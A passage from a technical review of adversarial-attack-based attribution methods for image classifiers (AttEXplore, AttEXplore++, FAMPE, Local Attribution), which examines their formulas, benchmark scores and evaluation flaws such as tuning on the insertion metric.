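is a slightly different network that works about as well as f, and attacking f through many such transformations resembles attacking many networks. Lin and colleagues used darker copies of the image, with pixel values divided by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Long and colleagues instead changed the strength of the image's frequencies at random. Combined with momentum, their attack on InceptionV3 fooled the same five networks 81% to 88% of the time.

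### Why transfer might help an explanation

Zhu and colleagues point out that training images usually lie far from the decision boundary, so the boundary's exact position depends partly on chance. An attack that stops just across it may have found a small irregularity, and the map would then highlight the pixels that lead there. This is less likely if many altered copies of the image also cross the boundary. AttEXplore averages the copies' gradients, so directions that raise the loss for only a few copies tend to cancel out, but it doesn't check whether the copies change class.

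Their other argument is about how maps are tested. One way is to show the network only the pixels that the map ranks highest and blank the rest. Blanking leaves many of the network's units inactive, which in effect shifts the decision boundary, so Zhu and colleagues want a map that still works after such a shift. This is a good reason to expect high insertion scores, because the insertion test uses partly blank images, but a weaker reason to expect the map to explain the decision on the full image accurately.

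The table uses invented numbers to show what averaging can remove. It gives the gradient of the loss for two pixels, first at the original photograph and then at four altered copies.

| Gradient at | Pixel a | Pixel b |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Copy 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Copy 2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Copy 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Copy 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average of the copies | 0.2 | 0 |

A saliency map ranks b first, but the average gives it a score of zero. The effect of b depends on the exact values of the other pixels, so an attacker who wants to fool other networks should ignore it. But b affects this network's output for this photograph, and fidelity concerns this network, including any behavior that other networks don't share. AttEXplore is therefore open to the same objection that Wang, Fredrikson and Datta raise against SmoothGrad, that it explains a smoothed copy of the network.

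Averaging can also weaken the attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* describes how sampling around each point leads to flatter parts of the loss surface, where examples transfer better but the attack is less potent.

### Changing inputs in place of weights

Zhu and colleagues call their approach model parameter exploration because they regard changing the image as a substitute for changing the network's weights. Their example is the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w = [1, 2] and x = [3, 4], so y = 11. Setting either x₁ or w₁ to zero removes the first term and gives y = 8. They conclude that exploring inputs is "to some extent" consistent with exploring weights. In their conference slides, they omit this qualification and call the effects on the model's decisions equivalent.

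The outputs do agree, but an attribution method uses gradients, and those differ:

| Change | Output | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ set to 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| w₁ set to 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Changing the input leaves the gradient of this model as it was, while changing the weight removes the model's dependence on x₁.

The analogy weakens further when several units share an input. If a second unit with weights [5, 1] receives the same inputs, its output is 19. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the two outputs to 8 and 4, whereas setting only the first unit's w₁ to zero lowers the first output to 8 and leaves the second at 19.

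For a deep network we can work out how far the analogy goes. The first layer computes Wx + b before any nonlinear step. AttEXplore's alterations amount to a linear transformation T of the image plus some noise n, and

W(Tx + n) + b = (WT)x + (Wn + b)

Each altered copy therefore produces the same output as the original image would in a network with different first-layer weights. The later layers, which hold most of a deep network's weights, stay the same. This may matter, because Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *RaPA* that adversarial examples from existing attacks rely heavily on a small subset of the surrogate's weights, which limits transfer. Their attack therefore randomly prunes the weights themselves.

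AttEXplore's published formula doesn't use the gradient of the altered network, f′. By definition, that gradient passes back through the transformation to the original image, as it does in Long and colleagues' attack. Zhu and colleagues instead take the gradient with respect to the altered copy of the image, which gives the original network's gradient at a nearby image. This is probably the better choice for explaining one particular network, but it means that AttEXplore samples inputs rather than weights.

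### The procedure

AttEXplore starts from the original image with zero credit for every pixel. Its usual settings are N = 20 copies and 10 steps, and each step works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the current image and add fresh random noise to each.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform to each copy. This rewrites the image as a sum of waves, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture, without losing information.
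3. Multiply the strength of each wave by a random factor.
4. Reverse the transform to get an ordinary image again.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss for the original class at every copy, and average the N gradients to get g.
6. Move every pixel of the current image by η in the direction of the sign of its entry in g.
7. Multiply each pixel's movement by its entry in g, and add the product to its credit.

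The noise has a standard deviation of ε/255, so ε = 16 corresponds to 16 of an image file's 256 brightness levels. Long and colleagues draw the random factors evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. Zhu and colleagues' formula instead uses a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and they list σ = 16. That value would multiply many waves by more than ten and reverse many others, which would wreck the picture. Their settings also include a "mask control parameter" of 0.5, which suggests that they used Long and colleagues' rule. The factors treat all frequencies alike, whereas the later method FAMPE separates high frequencies from low ones.

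Because the movement in item 6 is η · sgn(gᵢ), the credit for pixel i simplifies to

Aᵢ(x) = Σₜ η · sgn(gᵢ(xₜ)) · gᵢ(xₜ) = η Σₜ |gᵢ(xₜ)|

where t runs over the steps. The map is therefore a sum of absolute smoothed gradients at ten points along the attack. No pixel can get negative credit, so the map can't separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. Zhu and colleagues also list a momentum of 1.0, which doesn't appear in their formulas. If momentum influenced the steps, a pixel could sometimes move against its current gradient and lose credit.

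The credits are also no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in the loss, a property called completeness that AGI and MFABA satisfy approximately. Zhu and colleagues derive their formula from a first-order Taylor expansion, which requires the gradient at xₜ itself, but their procedure uses the average gradient over altered copies instead. In the table above, moving pixel b would change the loss for the photograph, yet b gets no credit.

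With 20 copies per step and ten steps, AttEXplore uses 200 gradient evaluations, a quarter of AGI's maximum and about 18 to 50 times as many as MFABA usually uses. The copies in each step are independent, so a graphics card can process them together. Zhu and colleagues report a throughput of 47 images per second. The cosine transforms add computation that isn't included in the number of gradient evaluations. In Long and colleagues' attack, which also uses 20 copies and ten steps, the transforms took 0.60 of the 1.89 seconds per image on InceptionV3.

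### Scores against AGI

Zhu and colleagues tested AttEXplore on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table includes Grad-CAM, an older method that uses one gradient evaluation to produce a coarse, smooth heatmap from the features in a late network layer.

| Network and measure | Saliency map | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | AGI | AttEXplore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, insertion | 0.3974 | 0.3010 | 0.4496 | 0.4243 | 0.4732 |
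| InceptionV3, deletion | 0.0422 | 0.0230 | 0.1084 | 0.0439 | 0.0297 |
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.2560 | 0.2357 | 0.2541 | 0.3796 | 0.4197 |
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.0480 | 0.0202 | 0.0942 | 0.0465 | 0.0293 |
| VGG16, insertion | 0.2089 | 0.1423 | 0.3169 | 0.2585 | 0.3186 |
| VGG16, deletion | 0.0323 | 0.0150 | 0.0841 | 0.0319 | 0.0226 |

AttEXplore beats AGI on both insertion and deletion for all three networks, with insertion scores 0.040 to 0.060 higher, although AGI outscored it in a later paper. The deletion result is more encouraging, because better insertion can come with worse deletion. AGI's insertion score improved but its deletion score worsened as it used more attacks, and MFABA had the worst deletion scores in its own main test.

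Grad-CAM's insertion score is within 0.002 of AttEXplore's on VGG16 and higher than AGI's on two of the networks, but its deletion scores, where lower is better, are three to four times as high as AttEXplore's. This fits the earlier suspicion that the insertion test gives higher scores to smooth, compact maps, and it makes insertion alone a poor basis for ranking these methods.

Zhu and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of sliding small filters over it. AttEXplore had the best insertion score (0.470, against 0.428 for SmoothGrad and 0.425 for AGI), but SmoothGrad had a much better deletion score than AttEXplore (0.035 against 0.062). The difference between insertion and deletion scores was only 0.015 higher for AttEXplore than for SmoothGrad.

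The third test measured infidelity. The test changes the image at random, uses the map to predict how much the network's output will change, and squares the error, so a lower score is better.

| Network | Saliency map | BIG | AGI | AttEXplore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 4.078 | 3.928 | 3.839 | 3.728 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.696 | 0.708 | 1.003 | 0.671 |
| VGG16 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.880 | 0.600 |

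Zhu and colleagues say that AttEXplore shows the highest faithfulness, but on VGG16 both BIG and the saliency map have lower (better) infidelity. Unlike insertion and deletion, infidelity also depends on the size of a map's values. A map of all zeros predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the output. Any map with very small values will score close to that. Integrated Gradients scored between 66 and 125 on the three networks, possibly because its values were larger. Without the score of an all-zero map for comparison, we can't tell whether the small differences in the table reflect better predictions.

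### What more copies and more steps buy

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of copies and the number of steps, which together determine the amount of computation. The table lists their results in order of gradient evaluations. All of them use ε = 16.

| Steps × copies | Gradient evaluations | InceptionV3 insertion | InceptionV3 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
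| 10 × 1 | 10 | 0.4536 | 0.0282 | 0.3841 | 0.0262 |
| 1 × 20 | 20 | 0.4236 | 0.0281 | 0.3469 | 0.0249 |
| 2 × 20 | 40 | 0.4488 | 0.0291 | 0.3835 | 0.0261 |
| 10 × 5 | 50 | 0.4588 | 0.0300 | 0.3995 | 0.0282 |
| 5 × 20 | 100 | 0.4615 | 0.0307 | 0.3986 | 0.0287 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 0.4603 | 0.0301 | 0.4004 | 0.0291 |
| 10 × 20 | 200 | 0.4644 | 0.0313 | 0.4022 | 0.0309 |
| 30 × 20 | 600 | 0.4663 | 0.0339 | 0.4026 | 0.0339 |
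| 10 × 60 | 600 | 0.4679 | 0.0335 | 0.4037 | 0.0340 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the first ten gradient evaluations. With one copy per step, AttEXplore already has higher insertion scores than AGI on InceptionV3, ResNet-50 and VGG16 (0.2915 against 0.2585 on VGG16). Going from 10 evaluations to 200 raises the score by 0.011 on InceptionV3 and 0.018 on ResNet-50. Tripling the evaluations to 600 adds at most 0.004.

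A lower deletion score is better, but the score mostly rises as the number of copies, N, and the amount of computation increase. Zhu and colleagues describe both insertion and deletion as increasing with N, yet conclude that more copies improve the method. On ResNet-50, going from 10 to 60 copies raises insertion by 0.0033 and deletion by 0.0049, so the difference between the two scores falls.

Most of the improvements beyond 100 gradient evaluations may not be real, because they are no larger than the differences between two sets of results that Zhu and colleagues published for the same settings. With 20 copies, ten steps and ε = 48, the insertion scores in the two sets differ by about 0.002 on InceptionV3, 0.005 on ResNet-50 and 0.007 on VGG16.

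Extra steps seem to be a better use of computation than extra copies, since ten steps with one copy each beat one step with 20 copies while using half the computation. Moving along the attack may provide more information than sampling around the starting point. Another possible reason is that the procedure averages the copies' gradients with their signs, so they can cancel, but adds the steps' contributions as absolute values, which prevents cancellation. Averaging absolute gradients over 20 copies of the original image would distinguish between these explanations.

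The altered copies clearly affect the score. A version labelled "NoAttack", presumably the same procedure without them, scored 0.396 on InceptionV3, 0.258 on ResNet-50 and 0.212 on VGG16, each within 0.004 of the saliency map's score. A single random alteration per step raises the ResNet-50 score from 0.258 to 0.384 without extra gradient evaluations.

Stronger noise takes no extra computation either, and raising ε from 8 to 48 increased insertion from 0.4637 to 0.4732 on InceptionV3 and from 0.3962 to 0.4197 on ResNet-50. The main comparison with AGI used ε = 48, which gave the best insertion of the six values tested. With ε = 16, AttEXplore's lead on ResNet-50 shrinks from 0.040 to 0.023. Choosing ε on separate images would have made the comparison fairer.

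### AttEXplore++: other attacks in the same procedure

In December 2024, Zhu and colleagues replaced the frequency-based attack with other published attacks designed to transfer between networks, two of which did best. They call the general framework AttEXplore+ and the version that uses the best attack for each network AttEXplore++.

The first is MIG, which Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*. At every step, it computes Integrated Gradients for the current image, using 20 points, and combines the result with momentum from earlier steps. Ma and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients because, for the same image, Integrated Gradients maps differ less between networks than plain gradients do.

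The second is GRA, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2023). It samples gradients at random points near the current image and blends each with the current gradient. The current gradient has weight s, the cosine similarity between the two, and the neighbouring gradient has weight 1 − s, so the less similar they are, the more the neighbouring gradient counts.

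The table compares insertion scores for several attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. MaxViT-T is the network that combines convolution with attention.

| Attack | InceptionV3 | ResNet-50 | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain signed steps | 0.4056 | 0.2713 | 0.4567 |
| Momentum | 0.4186 | 0.2855 | 0.4065 |
| Random resizing | 0.4315 | 0.3265 | 0.3960 |
| Lin and colleagues' scaled copies | 0.4601 | 0.3398 | 0.4154 |
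| Frequency changes (AttEXplore) | 0.4614 | 0.4116 | 0.5882 |
| GRA | 0.4968 | 0.4377 | 0.6363 |
| MIG | 0.5335 | 0.4348 | 0.5251 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that more transferable attacks give better attributions. The first two columns are consistent with this, but on MaxViT-T, three techniques designed to improve transfer get lower scores than plain signed steps. Ma and colleagues note that attacks designed for convolutional networks transfer poorly when applied to vision transformers, so these techniques may not have improved transfer on MaxViT-T. Comparing how often each attack fools a second network with its insertion score would settle the question, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

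The next table gives the results for AttEXplore++ on all five networks, with the insertion score first in each cell and the deletion score second.

| Network | SmoothGrad | AGI | AttEXplore | AttEXplore++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.2933 / 0.0206 | 0.4230 / 0.0424 | 0.4614 / 0.0288 | 0.5335 / 0.0496 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2330 / 0.0180 | 0.3792 / 0.0450 | 0.4116 / 0.0310 | 0.4377 / 0.0353 |
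| VGG16 | 0.1407 / 0.0134 | 0.2725 / 0.0308 | 0.3032 / 0.0206 | 0.3494 / 0.0239 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.6432 / 0.1119 | 0.6079 / 0.1655 | 0.5882 / 0.1293 | 0.6368 / 0.1750 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.4282 / 0.0346 | 0.4251 / 0.0692 | 0.4724 / 0.0610 | 0.4977 / 0.0795 |

AttEXplore++ scores 0.025 to 0.072 higher than AttEXplore on insertion across all five networks, but does worse on deletion on all of them. Insertion minus deletion improves clearly on the three convolutional networks, with the largest gain, 0.051, on InceptionV3. It improves by only 0.003 on MaxViT-T and 0.007 on ViT-B/16. Zhu and colleagues claim superior performance on all five networks, but SmoothGrad beats AttEXplore++ on both scores on MaxViT-T.

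Part of the improvement arises because Zhu and colleagues picked the best of several attacks for each network and reported its score on the same task they used to pick it. They say they used GRA for VGG16, but the score of 0.3494 is from MIG, and GRA scored 0.3257.

The scores varied very little when the tests were repeated with three random seeds. But they are averages over many images, so they could stay stable even if the map for an individual image changed considerably from one seed to the next.

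MIG also brings back the black baseline that adversarial attacks were meant to replace, and baseline blindness with it. If the baseline is black, an exactly black pixel has an integrated gradient of zero at the first step. The sign of that gradient is also zero, so the attack never moves the pixel and never gives it credit. AttEXplore's own frequency-based attack avoids this problem because its gradients don't involve a baseline.

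Zhu and colleagues don't state how many steps AttEXplore++ takes. At ten steps, with the 20 points per step that Ma and colleagues used, the MIG version would need 200 gradient evaluations, as many as AttEXplore. At the 25 steps Ma and colleagues used for their own attacks, it would need 500.

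## FAMPE: choosing which image frequencies to disturb

AttEXplore disturbs all of an image's frequencies by the same random rule, and tripling the number of disturbed copies hardly improves its insertion score. FAMPE (Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer) uses the same attack and the same 200 gradient evaluations per image, but treats low and high frequencies separately. This is meant to raise fidelity by improving the copies rather than adding more. Yavari and colleagues first posted the method in October 2025 and have since revised the paper and its claims. The results below are from the October 2026 revision unless otherwise noted.

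### What low and high frequencies carry

FAMPE splits an image into waves of different frequencies using the Fourier transform, which is closely related to AttEXplore's cosine transform. The low-frequency waves represent the overall shapes of objects, and the high-frequency ones represent edges and texture.

Networks can classify many images from either the low or the high frequencies alone. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. When only the lowest frequencies remained, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. When only high frequencies remained, accuracy was above 50%, although a person could hardly see anything in the pictures. Because these networks were trained only on filtered pictures, their accuracy doesn't show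 how much an ordinary network relies on each band. However, Yin and colleagues also added waves of a single frequency to the inputs of ordinary networks and found the networks highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) argues that convolutional networks use the high-frequency part of an image, which makes their behaviour seem unintuitive to people.

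### The cutoff and the two weights

FAMPE makes each altered copy in four steps:

1. Add a little random noise to the current image.
2. Apply the Fourier transform, and split the waves into a low band and a high band at a cutoff frequency.
3. Multiply the low band by α and by random factors centred on 1. Multiply the high band by 1 − α and by separate random factors centred on 1.
4. Add the two bands together and reverse the transform.

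The setting α runs from 0 to 1. The split is gradual, so frequencies near the cutoff belong partly to both bands. FAMPE then averages the gradients over 20 copies, moves the image and accumulates credit exactly as AttEXplore does.

The cutoff depends on the image. Let F(u, v) be the strength of the wave with u cycles across the picture and v cycles down it, and let its radius be √(u² + v²). The cutoff is the smallest radius r for which

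Σ |F(u, v)|² over waves with radius up to r ≥ 0.9 × Σ |F(u, v)|² over all waves

Both sums leave out the wave of radius 0, which is the average brightness. Suppose the waves at radius 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hold 60%, 25%, 8%, 4% and 3% of the energy. The running totals are 60%, 85% and 93%, so the cutoff is 3. A photo of a bird against a plain sky gets a smaller cutoff than a photo of a bird on pebbles. Natural images concentrate their energy in the low frequencies, so most cutoffs are small. The high band then contains most of the waves but only about a tenth of the energy.

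Yavari and colleagues say α sets how strongly FAMPE disturbs each band, but the weights multiply the image content as well as the noise. In this invented example, the photograph has one low-frequency and one high-frequency wave, and the random factors are 1.2 and 0.7.

| | Low-frequency wave | High-frequency wave |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 100 | 10 |
| Copy with α = 0.1 | 12 | 6.3 |
| Copy with α = 0.5 | 60 | 3.5 |
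| Copy with α = 0.9 | 108 | 0.7 |

With α = 0.1, the copy is a faint image dominated by edges, while with α = 0.9 it is blurred, with almost no fine detail. A low α therefore removes most of the low frequencies instead of leaving them undisturbed, and α mainly determines which frequencies the copies keep. Applying the weights only to the noise would have matched the description better.

### Which axioms hold

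The first version of the paper claimed that FAMPE satisfies both sensitivity and implementation invariance. The current version claims only implementation invariance, and only if the two networks being compared receive the same random draws and have gradients at every point where FAMPE computes them. Two networks with identical outputs then have identical gradients, so FAMPE produces identical maps for them.

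Yavari and colleagues derive an approximate form of completeness instead of sensitivity. As with AttEXplore, the weak point is that the derivation uses the copies' average gradient in place of the gradient at the image. This substitution is even more doubtful here, because FAMPE's best setting for one of the networks below makes copies that have lost nine tenths of their low frequencies, and such copies are very different inputs from the photograph.

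### Insertion scores on five networks

Yavari and colleagues tested values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They call the value with the highest average insertion score for a given network α* and recommend using it for every image on that network.

| Network | α* | Insertion at α* | Deletion at α* | Worst α | Insertion at worst α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.4 | 0.531 | 0.099 | 1.0 | 0.406 |
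| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.358 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.253 |
| VGG16 | 0.8 | 0.291 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.218 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.1 | 0.442 | 0.197 | 1.0 | 0.357 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8 | 0.503 | 0.161 | 0 | 0.320 |

At α*, FAMPE's insertion score is higher than AttEXplore's on four networks, with the largest gain, 15.4%, on MaxViT-T. The two methods score about the same on InceptionV3. Yavari and colleagues ran both methods on the same images with the same settings. Their AttEXplore scores differ from those Zhu and colleagues published, so only comparisons within this experiment are reliable.

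The worst α scores 19% to 36% below the best, but it is always 0 or 1, where the copies lose nearly all of one band. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the gap shrinks to between 7% and 26%, and α = 0.5 is never more than 9% below the best, so there is less reason to tune α than the full range suggests.

Some of FAMPE's improvement may come from using fainter copies of the image rather than from favouring one frequency band. Setting α = 0.5 gives both bands the same weight, so it hardly separates them and mainly halves the strength of every wave, much like the darkened copies in Lin and colleagues' attack. On MaxViT-T this setting scores 0.404, while the 15.4% gain implies a score of about 0.383 for AttEXplore. About a third of the gain is therefore present before α favours either band. Yavari and colleagues ran a control in which FAMPE passes all frequencies at full strength, and it reproduced AttEXplore's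 scores to within 0.003. This rules out other differences in the code, but a control at half strength would be needed to separate the effect of the weighting from that of fainter copies.

The best α doesn't depend on the type of network. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples mislead convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies mislead transformers. This would suggest using mostly low frequencies for the transformer ViT-B/16, but FAMPE also works best with them on the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG16. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because α concerns the content that the copies keep, and Chen and colleagues studied the adversarial examples themselves.

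The high-frequency setting on MaxViT-T need not contradict *Saliency Strikes Back*, in which Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) improved gradient-based maps by filtering high frequencies out of the gradient. They traced many of these frequencies to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch and so sends the gradient back through scattered points. The gradient can therefore contain fine detail that is an artefact of the network's design, even when the fine detail in the photograph is real evidence.

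### Running time

The table gives the number of passes per image and the time on VGG16, measured on an Nvidia RTX 4090 card.

| Method | Backward passes | Forward passes | Seconds per image | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 800 | 401 | 1.073 | 3.68 |
| AttEXplore | 200 | 200 | 0.292 | 1.00 |
| FAMPE, fixed α* | 200 | 200 | 0.300 | 1.03 |
| FAMPE, α chosen per image | 310 | 431 | 0.837 | 2.87 |

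With a fixed α*, the Fourier transforms and masks add only 3% to AttEXplore's time, but α* must first be found once for each network. Testing eleven values of α on 1,000 images, with 200 gradient evaluations per image for each value, takes 2.2 million evaluations. That is nearly an hour on VGG16 at the measured speed, not counting scoring. A smaller sample would probably be enough, because neighbouring values of α usually give similar scores.

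### Choosing α for each image

The best α also varies from image to image. On MaxViT-T, α = 0.1 has the highest average score, but only 19% of images score highest there, while 26% do so at α = 0. An image's own frequencies hardly predict its best α on this model. Of the 1,000 images, 410 combine a small cutoff with a low best α, compared with the 429 expected if cutoff and best α were independent.

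Yavari and colleagues therefore built a selector that tries all eleven settings of α on the image. For each one, the selector makes a rough map with 10 gradient evaluations and scores it with a shortened insertion test of 11 forward passes. FAMPE then makes a full map with the α that scored best. The trials add 110 gradient evaluations and 121 forward passes. Running time rises to 2.87 times AttEXplore's, although the passes, however they are counted, only roughly double at most. The extra slowdown is probably because many small trials use the graphics card less efficiently than one large batch.

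Per-image selection raises the insertion score on all five networks, by as much as 24.4%. Luck probably explains little of this gain, because the final map comes from a separate full run and a lucky trial shouldn't carry over to it. By the insertion score alone, the selector is a much better use of computation than extra copies.

### Choosing a setting by the score that judges it

This gain is partly circular. The selector picks the map that scores best on a short insertion test, and the evaluation then uses a longer one, so we should expect a higher score. Any bias in the test towards one kind of map, such as maps with compact patches, will also affect the choice of α.

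The fixed α* has a milder form of the problem. Yavari and colleagues chose it on the same 1,000 images that they used for the final scores, whereas Muzellec and colleagues chose their filter's cutoff on training images. The overlap probably matters little. On ResNet-50, for instance, the scores for α = 0.7 and α = 0.8 differ by only 0.0003, so picking the wrong one would barely change the result. Choosing α* on separate images would remove this bias, but the insertion score would still be used both to choose α* and to evaluate the method.

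An early version of the FAMPE paper shows how much selecting scores can affect the results. For each image, it took the highest insertion score and the lowest deletion score from eleven full maps, even if the two scores came from different maps.

| Network | AttEXplore | FAMPE, best single α | FAMPE, best α for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.424 | 0.422 | 0.480 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.349 | 0.325 | 0.390 |
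| VGG16 | 0.288 | 0.280 | 0.329 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.574 |

FAMPE beat AttEXplore on all four networks this way, but with a single α it did so only on MaxViT-T. Taking the best of eleven tries would improve the score of any method whose maps vary at random, and AttEXplore had only one try. The current version is clearly better because it reports the fixed setting and the selector separately.

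Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, take the opposite approach and optimise the insertion and deletion scores openly. They train a second network on 10,000 images, none of them from the test set, to produce maps that score well, and then check the maps by other measures. On ResNet-50, they had to remove 17% of the image, most important pixels first, before the prediction changed, compared with 31% for Integrated Gradients. This is still a removal test, so it isn't fully independent of the scores they optimised. Their maps also passed the sanity check of randomising the network's weights, as AGI's did.

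After training, Møller and colleagues' method takes about 0.004 seconds per image, while FAMPE with its selector takes 0.837 seconds on VGG16 with the same type of graphics card. Someone who fully trusts insertion and deletion scores therefore has little reason to search for a good α one image at a time.

### Higher insertion without better localization

A localization score is a useful check because the selector doesn't optimise it. It also leaves less room for tuning than a fidelity score, because localization measures usually have at most one setting to choose, while fidelity measures have at least three (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024, *From Flexibility to Manipulation*).

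Yavari and colleagues measured localization with two metrics. The pointing game checks whether a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box around the object, and the energy ratio is the share of the map's total credit inside that box. With a fixed α*, localization improved clearly on MaxViT-T. On ResNet-50, only the energy ratio improved, and the gain was slight. On the other three networks, localization stayed the same or got worse, even though insertion had risen on two of them.

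Per-image selection raised insertion scores in every case but improved localization in only three of ten comparisons. On InceptionV3, it lowered the energy ratio below AttEXplore's. Yavari and colleagues therefore recommend the fixed α* as the default and, before relying on the selector, checking it against an independent measure.

These localization results don't confirm that the higher insertion scores reflect more faithful maps. If the selector mostly found maps that matched the network better, and the network mostly relied on the object, localization should have improved more often. The selected maps aren't necessarily less faithful, though, since a network may rely on background outside the box. The MaxViT-T result at fixed α* is the most convincing in the paper because both kinds of score improved.

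*Applicability study of AI attribution methods for ophthalmic image classification* (Yavari, Schmoll and colleagues, 2026) used AttEXplore to explain a network that detects diabetic eye disease. In one scan of a diseased eye, the map had an insertion score of 0.972 but missed the areas without blood flow, which are an important sign of the disease. The network may not have needed those areas for its diagnosis. If so, the map was faithful to the network but of limited use to a doctor.

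## Local Attribution: keeping the attacks close to the image

AttEXplore and FAMPE take a fixed number of attack steps, usually ten, and keep assigning credit after the network's prediction has changed. Zhu and colleagues introduced Local Attribution (LA) in 2024. It also uses attacks but keeps every point within a small distance of the image.

### The objection to later attack steps

Zhu and colleagues observe that after two or more attack steps, the altered image loses its original prediction. They argue that gradients at such points provide little information about the original decision. In their example of a cat photograph, we can ask how much the cat matters compared with the background while the cat is visible, but once its features are gone, it is hard to judge the importance of anything that remains. They conclude that no pixel should change much, because nobody knows in advance which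 pixels are important.

They apply the same objection to Integrated Gradients. If an image has four values, [6, 8, 6, 10], the point halfway to a black baseline is [3, 4, 3, 5]. They argue that a network will almost never receive such an input, so the network's gradient there is not a useful guide.

Researchers usually call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data. Zhu and colleagues instead call a point out-of-distribution if the network's decision there differs from its decision at the original image. A half-bright copy of a cat photograph may look unlike the training photographs, but it counts as in-distribution if the network still predicts "cat". An adversarial example that looks identical to the original counts as out-of-distribution, and so does a real training photograph of a dog. The definition therefore separates one side of the decision boundary from the other,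 and a network's unreliability on unfamiliar images is not by itself a reason to distrust everything beyond the boundary.

Unfamiliar images on the path may also do less harm than the objection implies. Kavak and Wachinger didn't test LA, but they did test two image generators of the kind other researchers had used to keep integration paths close to realistic images. They compared each generated path with a straight line between the same end points. With one generator, the straight line did better in 33 of 48 paired tests and worse in 3. With the other, it did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the remaining 25.

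### Are gradients past the boundary informative?

Wang and colleagues, who developed BIG, hold that an explanation should describe the change of decision. Several of LA's own developers have also supported this view. In their paper on AttEXplore++, two months after LA, Zhu and colleagues write that the features responsible for a shift from one class to another "play a crucial role" in the decision.

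The two views overlap more than they seem to. No point on BIG's ideal path is further from the image than the nearest adversarial example, so every point before the end keeps the original prediction. MFABA stops at the first change of class. The objection therefore applies mainly to AGI and AttEXplore, which can keep assigning credit past the boundary. But in LA's own tests, these two have higher insertion scores than BIG and MFABA on all four networks. The methods differ in other ways too, but we wouldn't expect this result if gradients past the boundary were mostly noise.

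More direct evidence comes from Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*. They use the straight path from a black image, and argue that its most informative gradients are those where the class score is rising fastest. Close to the original image, the score has often levelled off, and they consider the gradients there poor explanations. Their method, IDG, multiplies each gradient by the slope of the score along the path:

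IDGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (∂f/∂α) dα

On ResNet-101, this weighting raised the insertion score of Integrated Gradients from 0.513 to 0.546 and lowered its deletion score from 0.167 to 0.135. Placing more of the points where the classifier's score rises further improved the insertion score to 0.586 and the deletion score to 0.110. In one example, 31 of the 50 points fell in the first fifth of the path, where the picture is nearly black.

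In a larger test on 5,000 images, IDG beat AGI on both insertion (0.592 against 0.561) and deletion (0.108 against 0.172) on the same network. IDG used 50 gradient evaluations and about 50 extra forward passes per image. Walker and colleagues didn't compare IDG with LA, so gradients near the image haven't been tested directly against gradients where the score rises. Their results do show that points far from the image can improve a map.

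Earlier work also supports staying local. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* draws its reference images from a distribution around the input and integrates gradients along the paths from those images to the input. This consistently beat existing path methods in the paper's tests on image networks. The result doesn't imply that the prediction has to stay the same along the path.

### The local space and dark pixels

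LA allows pixel i to change by at most

εᵢ = xᵢ / s

where xᵢ is the pixel's value. The main experiments used s = 20, which limits the change to 5% of that value. Zhu and colleagues argue that large values usually mean strong activation and lower sensitivity to change, so bright pixels need more room. Each attack step uses half the limit. The table shows the credit from one untargeted step for four invented pixels, with 0 as black and 1 as white.

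| Pixel value | Size of gradient | Largest allowed change | Credit from one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

LA can't change the value of a black pixel, so the pixel gets no credit, however strongly the network responds to it. Integrated Gradients has the same baseline blindness, although LA has no baseline. Nearly black pixels can change only slightly, so LA would give little credit to the elephant in shadow.

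The rule also conflicts with a later argument by some of the same researchers. In describing the ABE framework, Zhu and colleagues justify signed steps as fair because each step changes every feature by the same amount. LA's steps change a white pixel 50 times as much as a pixel with a value of 0.02.

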